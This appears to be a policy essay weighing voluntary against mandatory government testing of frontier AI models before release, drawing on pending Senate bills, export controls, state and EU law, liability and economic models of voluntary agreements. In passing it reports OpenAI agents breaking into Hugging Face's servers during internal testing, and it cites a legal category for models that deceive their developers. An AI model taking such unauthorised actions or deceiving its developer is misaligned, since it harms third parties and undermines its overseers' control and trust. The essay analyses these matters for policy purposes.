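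The oldest of the bills is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced in September 2025. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025), the bill would give the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, 90 days to set up a programme to test advanced AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Companies that did not comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day, ten times the minimum in Warner's July bill.

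The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require companies to take part in the programme before releasing a model, but they would not have to pass any test. This puts it between compulsory testing and licensing. The bill would cover models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same computing threshold as Biden's 2023 order, and it has the same weakness.

### Amodei's plan

On 30 November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a plan for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The plan would require risk assessments and outside testing, with evaluators working inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. A developer with a much stronger new model would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

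The other proposals concentrate on release, but a developer's own staff may use a model for months before that. The summer's best-known incident, OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, happened during internal testing. Evaluators inside the company could examine a model at that stage, but they would need access to some of the company's most valuable secrets and would have to stay independent of people they worked with every day.

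An unsigned proposal from the same month, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would also put examiners inside the companies, on the model of federal supervision of large banks and nuclear plants. It adds a common scale, which Amodei's examiners would also need. Government scientists would publish hazard levels for AI within six months, each with required safeguards, as health officials already do for laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

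Anthropic had already asked Congress in June for mandatory independent testing and for government power to block or delay a dangerous release. The proposal would apply to models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending (Quartz, 2026). The financial threshold exempts small firms, which weakens one version of the complaint that such plans favor incumbents. In an essay that month, Amodei wrote that the company had been warier of legislation in 2023 and 2024 because the general dangers were clear, but not the form they would take or how to test for them. He argued that a law written that early might have produced mostly pointless paperwork.

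The table sets these proposals beside the two voluntary arrangements of 2026.

| Measure | Who must act, and when | Who tests | Power over release | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June order | Nobody; developers may volunteer models that pass a hacking threshold | Federal agencies led by the NSA, for up to 30 days | None | None |
| September accord | Six companies, by their own promise | An internal team and an auditor the company hires | None | None |
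| Warner, July | Providers of models that could seriously endanger security, the economy or health, 21 days before release | NSA | A 21-day wait, no veto | At least $100,000 a day |
| Warner, September | Frontier developers, 45 days before release | AI Safety Board | A 45-day wait, plus binding standards | Standards with the force of law |
| AI Kill Switch bill (House text) | Developers of the most powerful systems, at all times | No test before release | None before release | Federal order to slow or shut down a system |
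| Hawley-Blumenthal | Developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, before release | Department of Energy | No release without taking part | At least $1 million a day |
| Amodei, November | Frontier developers, during training and afterwards | Outside testers, and evaluators inside the company | Government could block risky training | Government orders |

### How the Senate bills stopped

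On 29 September, the day of the White House accord, Warner asked the Senate to pass his second bill by unanimous consent. This procedure skips committee work and a recorded vote, but a single objection blocks the request. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected. Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican who has long opposed new federal powers, stopped Kennedy's bill.

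Cruz gave several reasons, according to Roll Call. He thought the bill gave too much authority to the safety board and the Commerce Department, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He said federal standards must also deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and that Congress should not legislate hastily or behind closed doors. He described AI development as an economic and ideological race with China.

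The complaint about haste is fair, since the bill did not even have a number when Warner asked the Senate to pass it. The complaint about authority is harder to reconcile with other reports. Two weeks earlier, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft from Senate negotiators that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, give the government power to block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Cruz said he was still working on a bill about catastrophic risk with John Thune, the Republican leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. If theirs is the reported draft, Cruz can accept quite a strong federal power provided that judges check it and federal law overrides state AI laws.

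On the day of Cruz's objection, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators in those talks might not introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election. Hawley and Blumenthal had been pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. That bill had gone to Cruz's committee a year before. After the objection, Warner promised to keep pushing, Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*.

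*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) notes that after the election, Democrats will take control of both chambers in January 2027, and that their leaders have called for a bill. Every bill described here expires with the current Congress on 3 January, so sponsors will have to start again. Cruz will lose his chairmanship, but he and Paul can still block unanimous consent, most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and Trump can veto whatever passes. A mandatory testing law in 2027 would therefore need support from a fair number of Republicans, and Hawley and Kennedy are evidence that some would support one.

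### What the president could compel without Congress

**The Defense Production Act.** Biden's officials used this law to make developers report on their models, and a president could do so again. It allows the government to demand information needed to judge the country's industrial capacity for defence, and to inspect a company's records, premises and property. The government might argue that a model is property and that testing it is a form of inspection, but that would be a new reading of the act. These powers do not allow the government to stop a release. Wilful refusal carries a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison, so the financial penalty is trivial for the company itself. Congress also has to renew most of the act periodically, and a later president can drop any reporting rule made under it, as Trump did.

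**Procurement.** The government can refuse to buy from a company that won't submit to testing. It already sets other conditions on the AI it buys. MeriTalk reports that in December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to make sure that this AI is "truthful" and does not favour "ideological dogmas". If a contract can require that, it can presumably require a test of hacking ability. But a company can avoid the test by giving up government business. A contract also may not cover a model that the company sells only to other customers, and it has no effect on a developer that releases its model's parameters for free.

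**Export controls** have proved the strongest of the three. On 12 June, ten days after the voluntary order, Commerce Secretary Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos or Fable models, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic turned the models off for everybody because it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice. A second letter on 26 June let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. The same day, another developer released its new models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request. The restrictions ended on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026).

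The legal basis was weak in places. Commerce relied on its power to put interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a rule about goods that might reach foreign military intelligence services. Mayer Brown's lawyers point out that it had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, or remote use of a model as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised companies that remote access to software was not an export, and a bill to let it control such access was still pending in Congress. The military intelligence rule is also an odd basis for a licence requirement covering all foreigners, because it is aimed at the intelligence services of particular countries. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) likewise called the use of export law unprecedented.

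An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. Now that the restrictions have ended, the customer may have little left to sue over. If so, the courts could leave the question of the department's authority undecided until another letter is issued.

Export law also leaves a gap because it covers only foreigners' access. It worked like a ban in June only because Anthropic could not quickly sort its users by nationality. A developer that could verify its customers' nationality might keep selling a dangerous model to Americans.

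The procedure drew as much criticism as the law. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted that the government had published neither the order nor its reasons, and that without broader safety rules Commerce might have only one-off private directives to use. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the decision and that none was required to, according to S&P Global (2026). In August, Sen. Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators complained about unpredictable oversight and opaque standards (Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

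Frazier and Rozenshtein warned in May that without a settled process the government would get access through back channels, on terms set case by case. The events of June fit that description rather well. They also weaken the argument that a statute would bring government control into a field otherwise free of it. Companies might reasonably prefer Warner's 45 days, which they can plan for, to a letter that arrives after launch.

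### Does the First Amendment protect the release of a model?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, meaning a rule requiring official permission to publish. If releasing a model is speech, a licensing law would be very hard to defend in court.

The best precedents for this argument come from encryption cases. In the 1990s the government classed strong encryption software as a munition and required an export licence to publish its source code online. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued, and in 1999 a federal appeals panel held in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* that his code was speech and the licensing scheme an unlawful prior restraint. The full court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion, and the government relaxed its rules before any final ruling. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000)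 another appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

There are several replies:

- A model's parameters are billions of numbers that nobody reads for their ideas. Even for ordinary code, the appeals court in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) let the government regulate what a program does. It upheld an order against posting software that unlocked DVDs. A rule triggered by the ability to break into computers is a rule about function.
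- Most frontier companies never publish their parameters. They sell access to a service, which looks less like publishing a book. The objection is therefore strongest for open-weight models, the ones that a government has most reason to examine before release.
- Compulsory testing without a veto asks for no permission. It does impose a delay, though, and a court might treat 45 days of enforced silence as a restraint if it thought the model was speech in the first place.

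Even a real prior restraint can survive a court challenge if it has the right safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film censorship law but said an acceptable one would need a quick decision, a prompt court hearing, and the burden of proof on the censor. Cruz's independent judges would help a licensing law meet that standard. A secret benchmark with no appeal would fare badly under it if the benchmark ever became compulsory.

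Disclosure laws face a milder version of the same problem, because the First Amendment also limits what the government can force people to say. In 2024 an appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report on how they moderate content. A law requiring reports of test results and security incidents would probably be safer from challenge, because those reports are more factual. The Supreme Court has not decided whether releasing an AI model is speech. The replies to the First Amendment objection seem to me stronger for a required test than for a licence.

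### Binding law in California, New York and the European Union

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of the largest models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later.

| Law | Main scope | Before or at release | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Maximum fine |
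|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations; most duties fall on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework, and a report on the new model | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Much the same | Much the same | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Notify the Commission; test the model, including by simulated attack; assess and reduce its risks | "Without undue delay"; an accompanying code of practice sets 2 to 15 days | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

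None of the three laws makes a developer hand its model to a government tester before release. The two state laws require a company to publish and follow a plan for handling catastrophic risks, but let it write the plan itself. The EU law goes further by requiring the developer to test its model and reduce the risks it finds. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself, and can order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. A company with $10 billion in worldwide turnover could be fined up to $300 million in Europe and up to $1 million per violation in California.

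*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), finds that these laws have converged on similar methods, including disclosure and risk assessment, but differ in what they govern. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), lists Illinois as another state with such a law.

For hacking, how a law defines an incident may matter more than its reporting deadline. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require harm, mostly death or injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk. A model that broke into another company's servers without hurting anyone might not fit any of the four. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI told European regulators about the Hugging Face break-in, and that recent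 assessments cast doubt on whether US state laws could handle such an event. One report does not prove that the European system works, though, as the rest of the title (*If We're Lucky*) suggests.

### What federal preemption would change

Under the Constitution, a valid federal law preempts, or overrides, conflicting state law. Congress can set a floor, which lets states add stricter rules, or a ceiling, which stops them from doing so. Cruz wants something closer to a ceiling, but in September a coalition including Consumer Reports and Common Cause asked the Senate for a floor, along with binding government standards and mandatory independent audits, in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026).

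Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released one of the main House proposals in June, a draft that would suspend state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the duties in the draft closely tracked those in state laws. Californians would have lost little protection at first, but states could not have responded to new dangers later. California's legislature passed a much stricter bill in 2024, with outside audits and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The governor vetoed it, and the suspension would have kept the state from trying again.

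The successor bill, the FRONTIER Act, offers more in exchange. It would set uniform national standards, with independent audits and duties that grow with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The text from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines catastrophic risk as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that three of the bill's four triggers for reporting an incident require no harm, the reverse of California's list. The bill would also cut the reporting deadline from the draft's 15 days to 72 hours. A federal ceiling at this level would therefore improve on SB 53 for reporting hacking incidents.

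The administration has tried other ways to block state AI laws. In 2025 the Senate removed a ban on state AI regulation from a Republican budget bill after a compromise between Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee collapsed (PBS, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but the Justice Department can challenge state laws in court. It joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). If such a lawsuit succeeds, it removes state rules without creating federal ones.

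### Liability after harm

Another approach is to let companies release what they like and make them pay for any damage they cause. Two cases from autumn 2026 show how this might work for models that hack.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. Such an inquiry can obtain company information without a new statute. Anthropic has told investors that the inquiry could lead to changes in how the company designs its models.

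But the FTC's powers do not fit the problem well. A deception case needs a false or misleading claim, so a company that promises little is unlikely to face one. The September accord may matter here, because its signatories have made public promises and breaking them could be deceptive. An unfairness case needs actual or likely substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid. The commission usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of these general rules, but it can order the company to change its behaviour and seek fines if it disobeys.

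California sued OpenAI on 16 November, about four months after the break-in at Hugging Face, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The state argues that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If it wins, every developer will have a strong reason to isolate its tests properly, even without a rule specifying how.

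This is close to the easiest case a plaintiff could hope for. OpenAI's own agents carried out the attack, the company disclosed it, and the victim knew whom to blame. Suppose criminals instead use a released model to write an exploit and shut down a hospital. Investigators may never learn which model the criminals used, particularly if it was an open-weight model running on their own machines. If investigators find out, the developer will reply that the criminals caused the harm and that the hospital had failed to install a patch. A court could take years to resolve the dispute, and the model would be obsolete by then.

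Liability also cannot give defenders a head start. It can make developers more careful in advance, and more willing to volunteer for testing if a clean result would help them in court. It is therefore useful alongside scrutiny before release, but would be a poor replacement for it. A federal preemption clause would need careful wording to preserve these incentives, because a broad one could bar state lawsuits like California's along with state safety rules.

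## What theory says for and against making scrutiny compulsory

A hospital that loses its computers to an AI-written exploit may never have bought the model, and it had no say in how carefully the developer tested it. Economists call a cost to people outside a transaction an externality, and the case for compulsory testing starts from this kind of harm. Objections to compulsory testing start from the costs of the testing itself, some of which also fall on outsiders.

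### Why a developer might test too little

A company deciding how much to spend on safety considers its own losses from an accident but has little financial reason to consider anyone else's. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that rival developers would also be harmed, since one company's carelessness could devastate the whole industry, and concludes that developers will take much less care than is efficient. The paper recommends compulsory insurance, a mandate that need not involve government testers. Preferably, the developers would jointly own the insurer, which would set standards for all of them.

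*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model to several competing firms, which build products on it. Competition generally pushes those firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The supplier, however, may invest less than that amount, because it isn't paid for all the benefit its spending creates. If Tsoy is right, developers underinvest even before counting the harm to outsiders, such as a hospital that gets hacked.

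Developers bear some of the harm themselves. If a model helped thieves empty a bank, its developer would lose customers and might be sued, and Anthropic gave up sales when it held back Mythos Preview. But the developer probably bears only a small share of the damage from an attack that spreads across thousands of networks.

The developer also knows things that outsiders don't, such as how the safeguards fail and what the model did in internal tests. In principle, a voluntary system can get developers to disclose this. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that if sellers can cheaply prove their quality, buyers will assume the worst of a seller that stays silent, so every seller except the worst has a reason to disclose its quality. This only works if buyers can see who took the test. The June order's benchmark is classified and the government has published no list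 of participants, so a bank can't tell a developer that did well from one that never applied. Publishing the list would restore some of the pressure to disclose without a new law.

### Shipping later than a rival

Frazier and Rozenshtein favour review but concede that a lab that takes part "ships later than one that doesn't". Its customers may not wait, so a company that would accept a month's delay if everyone else did may refuse to accept it alone.

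*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) attributes the pressure to race to impatience for returns, indifference to the harm a disaster would do to others, and the prize for beating a competitor. The remedies differ. Liability and insurance make a company pay for harm to others, while a testing rule that binds every competitor reduces the advantage a company gains by skipping the test. Neither liability and insurance nor a testing rule does much about impatience for returns.

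However, firms may hold back instead of racing. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that each choose how fast to develop at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed. When the risk of disaster is low and the firms discount the future enough, both race forever. When the risk is high, holding back is a stable outcome but racing is not. In between, either outcome can be stable, because each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. The threat of a future race can also persuade both firms to hold back now, though this is harder if they can hide what their models can do.

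Fudenberg and Koh model the speed of development, which is a much larger matter than a test before release. Still, their middle case suggests that government could help with little coercion. If two companies would each accept testing provided the other did, a rule only has to assure each that the other will be tested. Government testers could also reveal hidden capabilities, at least to officials. If the companies think the risk is low, assurance won't be enough and the rule will need penalties.

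*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some behavioural evidence for the same mechanism. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development while competing with an opponent. They responded to what the opponent had just done, and those who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. A company with lawyers and a board may decide differently from people playing a game, but the result fits the worry that trailing developers will leave a voluntary scheme. Those developers may also have the least money to spend on safety.

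A mandatory waiting period wouldn't end the race between companies. They could compete to submit first, and might submit an unfinished model to start the waiting period sooner. The testers would then be examining a different model from the one the public gets.

### The case for lighter scrutiny

Critics of early regulation think legislators will get it wrong. Dickinson and Frazier (2025) argue in *How Not to Embarrass the Future* that the best policy comes from experience and that hasty rules cut that learning short. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill contains a fair example of such a rule, a computing threshold that it would copy from Biden's 2023 order into statute.

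Learning from experience works well only when mistakes do little harm and can be reversed. Dickinson and Frazier's example of a new tool is the AI companion, and a company can quickly change a companion app that turns out badly, but nobody can recall an open-weight model. Testing is also a way of gaining experience. Congress could legislate only the duty to submit a model and let an agency set and revise the tests. That would address much of the worry about rules becoming outdated, but not the worry that the agency is incompetent.

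Marginal Revolution's *What the recent dust-up means for AI regulation* (March 2026) argues for informal oversight on the grounds that national security officials understand AI better than Congress does. The post says AI companies show these officials reasonably safe products because worried officials would go to the president and Congress, and stricter formal rules would probably follow. It judges that this had worked relatively well. This is a good argument for giving the testing to the NSA and keeping technical detail out of statutes, but a weaker one against a mandate, because the companies in this account behave well only because they fear a mandate.

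Others would rely on existing law. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium* prefers liability after harm to rules before release, because courts and legislatures have refined existing laws over decades. This is persuasive for discrimination in hiring, where the victim and the employer are both easy to find. But arguments about AI law in general often don't apply to hacking. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) count more than 1,200 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, almost 150 of which became law. They complain that the media call them all "AI legislation", whether they deal with deepfakes, biased decisions or rogue systems. Someone could oppose nearly all of these bills and still want the NSA to test a model that can break into browsers.

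A more serious objection is that compulsory review would delay defenders' access to useful models. According to a Washington Examiner opinion piece, *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026), some Trump officials wanted to regulate AI "like an FDA drug". Patients go without a good drug while the regulator studies it. Security engineers would likewise go without a model that is good at finding bugs, and flaws it could have found would stay open during the review.

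How much a review's delay hurts defenders depends on what attackers already have. If the model under review is the first of its kind, attackers have to wait too, so the delay hurts defenders much less than it seems to. If a similar model is already on sale, or its parameters are on the internet, attackers can use that one, and holding back the new model mostly hurts people who would have used it lawfully. A review is therefore most valuable for the first model to reach a new level of hacking ability, and less valuable after each equivalent release. A sensible rule, voluntary or mandatory, would raise its threshold for review over time.

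Congress can regulate companies that sell in the United States, but it can't compel a foreign laboratory that gives its model weights away. A mandate would still cover the American models that arrive first, and testing those shows officials what foreign and open-weight models will be able to do some months later.

### Does testing help China?

Trump gave competition with China as his reason for postponing the May order. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* quotes him saying that the United States was leading and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. Sacks reportedly made a similar case. In its best form, the argument is that the country with the strongest models finds software flaws first, which helps it both attack and defend. Strong models also help to build stronger ones, so a small lead grows. On this view, an American rule slows only American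 companies, because Chinese companies won't wait for the NSA.

The step about growth depends on what the rule delays. Suppose a company finishes a new model every four months and must wait one month before releasing each one. If work on the next model continues during the review, every model comes out one month late. If that work stops until the previous model is on sale, the delays add up, and the tenth model comes out ten months late. Rules about release are much closer to the first case, because the company can use its own model throughout the review and loses mainly revenue and what it would have learned from customers. Amodei's plan is closer to the second, because it would delay the use of a new model in building its successor. The China argument is therefore a serious objection to that plan but a fairly weak one to a 30-day test.

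A review would give the NSA the model earlier than it might otherwise get it, which is an advantage if the contest with China is about national security. But a month's delay could also lose foreign customers to a Chinese competitor, and the closer that competitor is, the larger the loss. Stopping companies from sharing models with allied countries that want to run their own tests would also seem counterproductive in competing with China, and an industry source asked Axios whether the 90-day window in the May draft would do that.

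The length of the review determines the delay, so a company that volunteers for a 30-day review loses the same month as one that the law compels. Compulsion adds delay only for developers that would have refused. Anyone who thinks a month is too long should therefore also object to the June order, as Sacks did.

### A worked example

The numbers below are invented, only to show how the arguments fit together. Suppose a new model creates a 2% chance of an attack that does $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is 0.02 × $10 billion = $200 million. Suppose also that a review before release would cut that chance by a quarter. The review would then reduce the expected damage by $50 million.

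The developer would bear a tenth of the damage, so the review would save it $5 million, but the delay would cost it $20 million in profit. It would decline the review, which would leave it $15 million worse off. The case for a mandate is that society as a whole would gain $50 million from the review and lose $20 million, leaving it $30 million better off.

Now suppose the delay also costs defenders $40 million because they find and fix flaws later. Society's $30 million gain becomes a $10 million loss, so a mandate would do harm. The developer still declines, which now happens to be the better choice for society too.

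Letting trusted partners use the model during the review can reverse the result again. If they account for three-quarters of its defensive value, the loss to defenders falls from $40 million to $10 million.

| $ million | Damage avoided | Developer's delay cost | Defenders' loss | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own view | 5 | 20 | not counted | −15 |
| Society, if defenders lose nothing | 50 | 20 | 0 | +30 |
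| Society, if defenders must wait | 50 | 20 | 40 | −10 |
| Society, with early access for partners | 50 | 20 | 10 | +20 |

Early access needs to save only a quarter of the defenders' $40 million loss for society to break even, because that reduces the loss to $30 million. Partners might also patch enough systems to make an attack less likely. If review and patching together cut the chance of an attack by 40%, they would avoid $80 million of damage and society would gain $50 million. But the developer's own saving would rise only to $8 million, so it would still refuse the review. Early access can therefore make a review good for society without making it good for the developer, unless partners pay for the model. In the original example, those payments would have to replace more than $15 million of the developer's lost profit before it volunteered.

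Under the White House order, partners wait while the NSA tests the model, so in the example the defenders' loss during the test stays at $40 million. Letting partners use the model from the first day would avoid most of that loss, but it would give a possibly dangerous model to more people before anyone in government had examined it. Defenders that aren't partners, such as a small hospital, would still get no early use of the model, although they benefit if the company that supplies their software is a partner.

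The answer also depends heavily on the chance of an attack, which nobody knows. With the other numbers fixed, the developer volunteers only if it puts that chance above 8%. Society gains from review if the chance is above 0.8% when defenders lose nothing, 1.2% when partners get early access, and 2.4% when all defenders must wait. A mandate improves on the developer's own choice when the chance is between society's threshold and the developer's 8%. That range is wide, but an estimate of 2% could easily be wrong by enough that the true chance falls outside it.

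The $20 million probably overstates the cost to society, too. If $12 million of it is profit that moves to a competitor, the competitor's gain offsets that part of the developer's loss, and the cost to society is $8 million. In the case where all defenders must wait, the result is then a gain of $2 million instead of a loss of $10 million.

### Voluntary agreements under threat of law

So far the developer has compared testing only with no testing, but it may behave differently if refusing could lead to something worse. Environmental economists have studied this situation since the 1990s, when governments began signing voluntary agreements with polluters.

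Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, model a regulator and a firm negotiating pollution cuts, both aware that a law may follow if they fail to agree. With a single firm, there is always some agreement that both prefer to having none. The more likely the law, the more pollution the firm generally agrees to cut. A likely enough law can lead to the ideal result, but does not always do so.

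In the worked example, joining the voluntary review leaves the developer $15 million worse off. Suppose a mandate would cost it $60 million, perhaps because the wait is longer and the paperwork heavier, and suppose that joining averts the mandate. The expected cost of refusing is then $60 million times the probability of a mandate. The developer joins if this exceeds $15 million, so it must think the probability is above 15/60, or 25%.

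This result depends heavily on the assumption that joining averts the mandate. If the chance of a mandate is 40% when the developer refuses and 30% when it joins, its decision to join saves only 10% of $60 million, or $6 million, and the developer stays out. Anthropic had a testing agreement with CAISI well before June 2026, but the Commerce Department still put export controls on its models. A company that saw this could reasonably doubt that cooperating would protect it.

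When a government makes a demand of several firms, each would prefer that the others meet it. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) gives an example with two identical firms, each earning $100 and emitting 10 units of pollution. The regulator wants total emissions of 16 units and threatens a tax if the firms miss that target. If both cut to 8, each earns $96. If only one acts, it must cut to 6 and earns $84, while the other still earns $100. If neither acts, the tax leaves each with $64. The stable outcome is that one firm makes all the cuts and the other makes none. They meet the target, but at a higher total cost than if they had shared the cuts.

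Only the total amount of pollution matters, so one firm can make up for another's emissions. AI testing is different, because a careful review of one company's model doesn't stop a competitor's untested model from exploiting software flaws. An industry-wide threat could therefore produce the same partial participation in AI testing, with a much worse result.

Companies can also use voluntary action to make a law less likely. In the model in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000), campaigning for a law is costly for the public, so firms can prevent a campaign by restraining themselves just enough. Under some conditions, firms and citizens both gain because they avoid an expensive political fight. The paper also found that firms released fewer toxic chemicals where more people belonged to conservation groups, its measure of the threat of regulation. In experiments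 with voters, activists and government officials, *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* found that fairly modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined.

In the model in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010), a firm's self-regulation leaves society worse off when the government then negotiates an agreement with the firm, and better off when the government can only legislate. If negotiation is possible, the regulator goes to the legislature only when talks fail. Because the firm has already done something, the regulator has less to gain from a law and puts less effort into getting one. This weakens the threat of legislation, so the firm can settle for a weaker agreement.

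The September accord is a plausible case of such a first move. Promises of internal audits could make senators less eager to pass a testing law, and that would in turn reduce the pressure on developers to take part in the NSA's tests. (The accord was not among Cruz's reported reasons for blocking Warner's bill, however.)

### What happens when an order disclaims a mandate

In the model of agreements under threat, the June order's rejection of licensing looks like a mistake because it removes the reason to join. With no chance of a mandate, the developer in the example would lose $15 million by joining and save nothing in return.

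A mandate is still possible despite the disclaimer, because Congress could pass one. Trump told reporters in September that he might set up a 10-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering giving the accord legal force. People close to the accord disagree about how seriously to take the prospect of a mandate. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks treated the matter as more or less settled. A company that agrees with Sacks has much less reason to volunteer than one that agrees with Amodei.

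A different theory fits the June order better. Lyon and Maxwell (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, noticed that American agencies often set up voluntary programmes when they had no serious threat to make. After a large lobbying campaign defeated the energy tax that President Clinton's administration proposed in 1993, the administration offered companies voluntary climate programmes instead. Johnson & Johnson joined several because the government gave it free software, technical advice and case studies. Lyon and Maxwell conclude that such programmes work like modest subsidies. They attract firms that can take part cheaply, the "low hanging fruit", but not firms whose costs are high.

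The June order offers inducements of this kind. A developer gets the NSA's assessment of its model, a say in choosing partners, and perhaps less trouble from the Commerce Department. If those were worth $9 million to the developer in the example, its loss from joining would fall to $6 million, and it would join once it put the chance of a mandate above 10%. Without any threat of a mandate, the benefits would have to be worth more than $15 million. The leading companies sell to the government and have the most to gain from its goodwill, so they could cooperate well even if the scheme were weak. The better test is whether a developer with no federal business, or one about to publish its model's parameters, also joins.

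*Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (Segerson 2018), a review of this literature, cites several scholars who think voluntary approaches work best alongside a strong threat of regulation. But governments can't simply choose how strong that threat will be. In the model in *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant 2003), a lobbying contest determines the chance of a mandate, so the companies that have to estimate that chance also influence it.

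### Responsive regulation

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed combining persuasion and force in a pyramid of enforcement. The regulator starts with persuasion at the broad base, where most of its dealings with companies should take place. If a company doesn't cooperate, the regulator moves up to warnings, then fines, then criminal penalties, and at the top takes away the company's licence. If the company improves, the regulator moves back down. They argue that having a severe sanction available makes persuasion work better, so the regulator will seldom need the sanction.

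A responsive scheme suits people who find the division between supporters of rapid release and supporters of extensive testing first too crude. Frazier (2026), in *The End of the AI Binary*, welcomed the collapse of that division. Under a responsive scheme, a developer that submitted its models on time and fixed what the testers found would get quick, light reviews. One that released a dangerous model untested would face compulsory testing next time, and might eventually need permission to release anything.

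In 2026, a federal official who is unhappy with a developer can ask it to cooperate or can use export controls, the nearest thing to a top sanction, to cut off its foreign customers. Federal policy has hardly any steps in between. Warner's July bill would add some, through warnings and daily fines.

Congress could also pass a standby law that made testing compulsory for any developer that released a model above the NSA's threshold without offering it for review. In the worked example, refusal would then carry a certain cost of $60 million instead of a speculative one, so the developer would volunteer. Little would change for cooperative companies. However, developers would need to be able to check in advance whether a model exceeded the threshold, and the current threshold is secret.

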